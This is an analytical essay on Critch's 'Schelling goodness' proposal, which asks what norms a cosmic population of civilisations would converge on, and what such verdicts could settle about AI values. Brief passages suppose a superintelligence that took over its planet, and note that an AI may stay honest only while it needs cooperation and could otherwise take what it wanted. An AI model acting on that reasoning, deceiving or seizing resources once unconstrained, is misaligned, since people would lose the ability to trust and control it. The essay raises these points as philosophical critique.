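| 10% | good | simple |
| 20% | bad | simple |
| 70% | good | hard to find |

In a poll, "good" would win by 80 percent to 20. The Schelling answer is less certain. Critch suggests that successful civilisations may be better at understanding norms, which would favour "good". But if we can't find the difficult reason for "good", we will see only the simple reasons for "bad" and wrongly guess "bad".

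Even people who know the difficult reason might answer "bad", because they know it is difficult. Suppose one of them thinks that a share h of the population has found it, and that the rest split one to two between "good" and "bad", as people with simple reasons do. This person expects h + (1 − h)/3 of the population to favour "good", which is more than half only if h is more than 1/4.

- If they think 70 percent have found the reason, they expect 80 percent to favour "good", so they answer "good".
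- If they think 10 percent have found it, they expect 40 percent to favour "good", so they answer "bad".

If everyone who knows the reason makes the lower estimate, the whole population answers "bad", although four-fifths believe the opposite. Critch describes matching as a way of removing noise from people's answers, and it can do that when their errors are random, but in this case it removes the better argument from their answers.

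It is hard to be sure of any verdict that rests on a simple argument, because a larger civilisation might know a longer argument that overturns it. Critch speculates that a mathematical proof could one day rule this out in some cases, but he doesn't offer one.

Fear can have the same effect as difficulty. Another reader imagined stopping people on the street in a dictatorship and asking what should happen to an opponent of the regime. Execution might be both the safe answer and the one each person would expect from the others. People might privately come to a better view without changing that answer, because it depends on what they publicly know about one another. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books, describes coups similarly. People side with whoever they expect others to side with, so each faction tries to become the Schelling point by managing public information.

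Huge distances would make it harder for civilisations to intimidate one another. But this reader thought the main reason to care about their answers was that they might be able to affect us, and one that could affect us could probably also threaten us.

### Whose question, and whose aliens?

In the discussion under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Wei Dai doubted that stealing would be an important question for everyone. People who program with AI agents routinely shut one down when it goes wrong and reclaim its resources. Dai imagined a civilisation of countless such agents, all aligned to one superintelligence that had taken over its planet. Its members might think stealing was good, because asking permission wastes time, or they might never think about it. On this view, humans worry about theft because we can't align one another's values and can't easily put seized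 resources to full use.

Critch answered that he had started from a mathematical account of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, not from human morality. While working on it, he noticed that agents last only where others tend to respect that boundary. "Stealing" was the closest English word for pulling something out across it. He also pointed out that in S(P,Q) he was only supposing that aliens are trying to answer this question, not claiming that real ones are.

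This reply defends the argument's logic. If Dai's civilisation had to play the game, it might well conclude that most of the other players have separate interests, and answer "bad". But someone still has to choose which questions to ask the imaginary population, and Dai's example suggests that different civilisations would choose different questions.

Critch himself raises another worry, that the imagined aliens may be projections of our own opinions. His main safeguard is to ask what a civilisation needs to function, rather than what aliens happen to like. He also recommends looking for verdicts that conflict with local opinion. His example is that it is probably good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, which he thinks most people now reject. He labels this as speculation, and few of his other verdicts would surprise his readers. We would expect that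 whether the verdicts were universal or he was projecting.

The choice of population raises a similar problem, since each civilisation may have its own idea of who is out there. Critch suggests averaging those ideas to get a new population, asking its members who they think is out there, and repeating until the result stops changing. One reader worried that this process would settle on beings who believe that only they exist.

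For example, suppose half of all minds are sociable and half are solitary. Sociable minds think that the cosmos contains equal numbers of both, and solitary minds think that it contains only solitary ones. After one round of averaging, the sociable share is half of 50 percent, or 25 percent, and each further round halves it again. Critch replied that civilisations do better when their members take account of one another. That is a reason to expect few solitary minds at the start, but in this example their share would approach 100 percent even if it started small.

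### Why act on the answer?

One reader saw no reason to behave as the cosmic population would recommend. This reader suspected that if you asked that population whether to follow your own sense of morality or the Schelling answer, the Schelling answer would be to follow your own sense. The reader's reasons were that the argument for doing so is simpler and that there are no other civilisations to coordinate with at the moment.

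Critch agrees that people should act on their judgement of everything relevant, and asks only that they consider these answers too. He accepts that logic alone can't take you from what a population would say to what you ought to do. His reasons for considering the answers are mostly practical. An agent that follows widely recognised norms is easier to trust, so it finds more partners and has fewer damaging fights. Other civilisations may also judge humanity one day by how it behaved, and Critch takes seriously the possibility that someone outside our world is already watching.

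The point about partners holds even without aliens, since it applies to any AI that has to deal with people and other AIs. But it gives an AI a reason to be honest only while it needs their cooperation. An AI that could take what it wanted would be in the same position as the AI project that can act alone, and the Schelling answer wouldn't restrain it.

### What the verdicts could settle about an AI's values

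Critch expects the same method to support several verdicts about AI. It is good for humans and AIs to treat each other with respect and kindness, and bad for one civilisation to destroy another. It is bad to permanently exclude humans or AIs from the beings one might cooperate with, but good to be cautious and to reward partners who are visibly trustworthy. He deliberately leaves out most of the detailed arguments because he would find it more reassuring if other people and AIs worked them out independently.

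An AI that gave real weight to these verdicts would avoid some of the worst futures. But each verdict establishes only whether something counts for or against a plan, not how much. If an AI could save a life by lying, "healing is good" would count in favor of the lie and "lying is bad" would count against it, but neither would settle whether the AI should lie.

The verdicts also do little to settle the extrapolation base, since "everyone alive" and "Nobel laureates" could both pass. The verdict about permanent exclusion comes closest, but it doesn't necessarily rule out starting from Nobel laureates, because their extrapolated wishes could later bring everyone else in. People can also cooperate with an AI without having their wishes extrapolated.

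Critch expects a population of Earthlings to have more specific answers than a cosmic population, and thinks the cosmic population would approve of such local variety. But to use S(P,Q) this way, an AI's designers would first have to decide who belongs in P. Living adults, children, animals and AI systems could all count as Earthlings, so the designers would have to settle much of the original question before they could ask the new one.

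*Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether "good" is a concept that different minds would naturally discover, contains a more demanding test. Anyone who had discovered such a concept should be able to tell which AI constitutions (written statements of the principles an AI should follow) are strictly better than others. The exchange discusses the thesis that neither humans nor language models have discovered it, and that human morals fail badly outside ordinary experience. Critch's verdicts would count against a constitution that encouraged theft, but they couldn't rank two constitutions that both forbade it.

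### Large and small civilisations

Critch counts answers by individual, so one civilisation with a trillion members would outvote 100 civilisations with a billion each. This gives every being equal weight but gives larger civilisations more weight than smaller ones, as with the two projects' circles of 1,000 and 10 members.

The weighting also affects which norms do well. Critch argues, in part, that norms which help civilisations grow will have more beings who hold them. A civilisation that stayed small because its members valued something more than growth would have little influence, however wise it was. Another reader considered weighting by resources, which would give much more influence to bacteria and to any single agent that had consumed its home planet.

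None of this is likely to change the answer about stealing, because a large civilisation needs internal order at least as much as a small one does. It could matter more for questions about how to treat the weak. One reader suggested that the Schelling answer would let powerful beings exploit sentient beings with no power. Critch disagreed, though he was less sure than he was about stealing. He thought most beings would want a norm of mercy in case they became powerless themselves.

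How much a civilisation would want a norm against exploiting the powerless depends on how likely it is to become powerless itself. Suppose it gains 1 from exploiting others if it stays powerful, and loses 100 from being exploited if it doesn't. If p is its chance of becoming powerless, the norm is worth having when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is more than about 1 percent. A small civilisation with strong neighbours could easily face that risk, but one that dominated its galaxy might not, and its members could be most of the respondents.

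"Stealing is bad" treats large and small agents alike in one respect, since thief and victim could trade places without changing the verdict. But it protects only agents that can coordinate with others and have resources that others recognise as theirs. One reader explained that shutting down a coding agent isn't stealing because such agents currently have no recognised claim to any resources. Another asked what would stop a vast coalition of civilisations from deciding that humans have no such claim either, just as we see oysters or the mitochondria in our own cells as having none.
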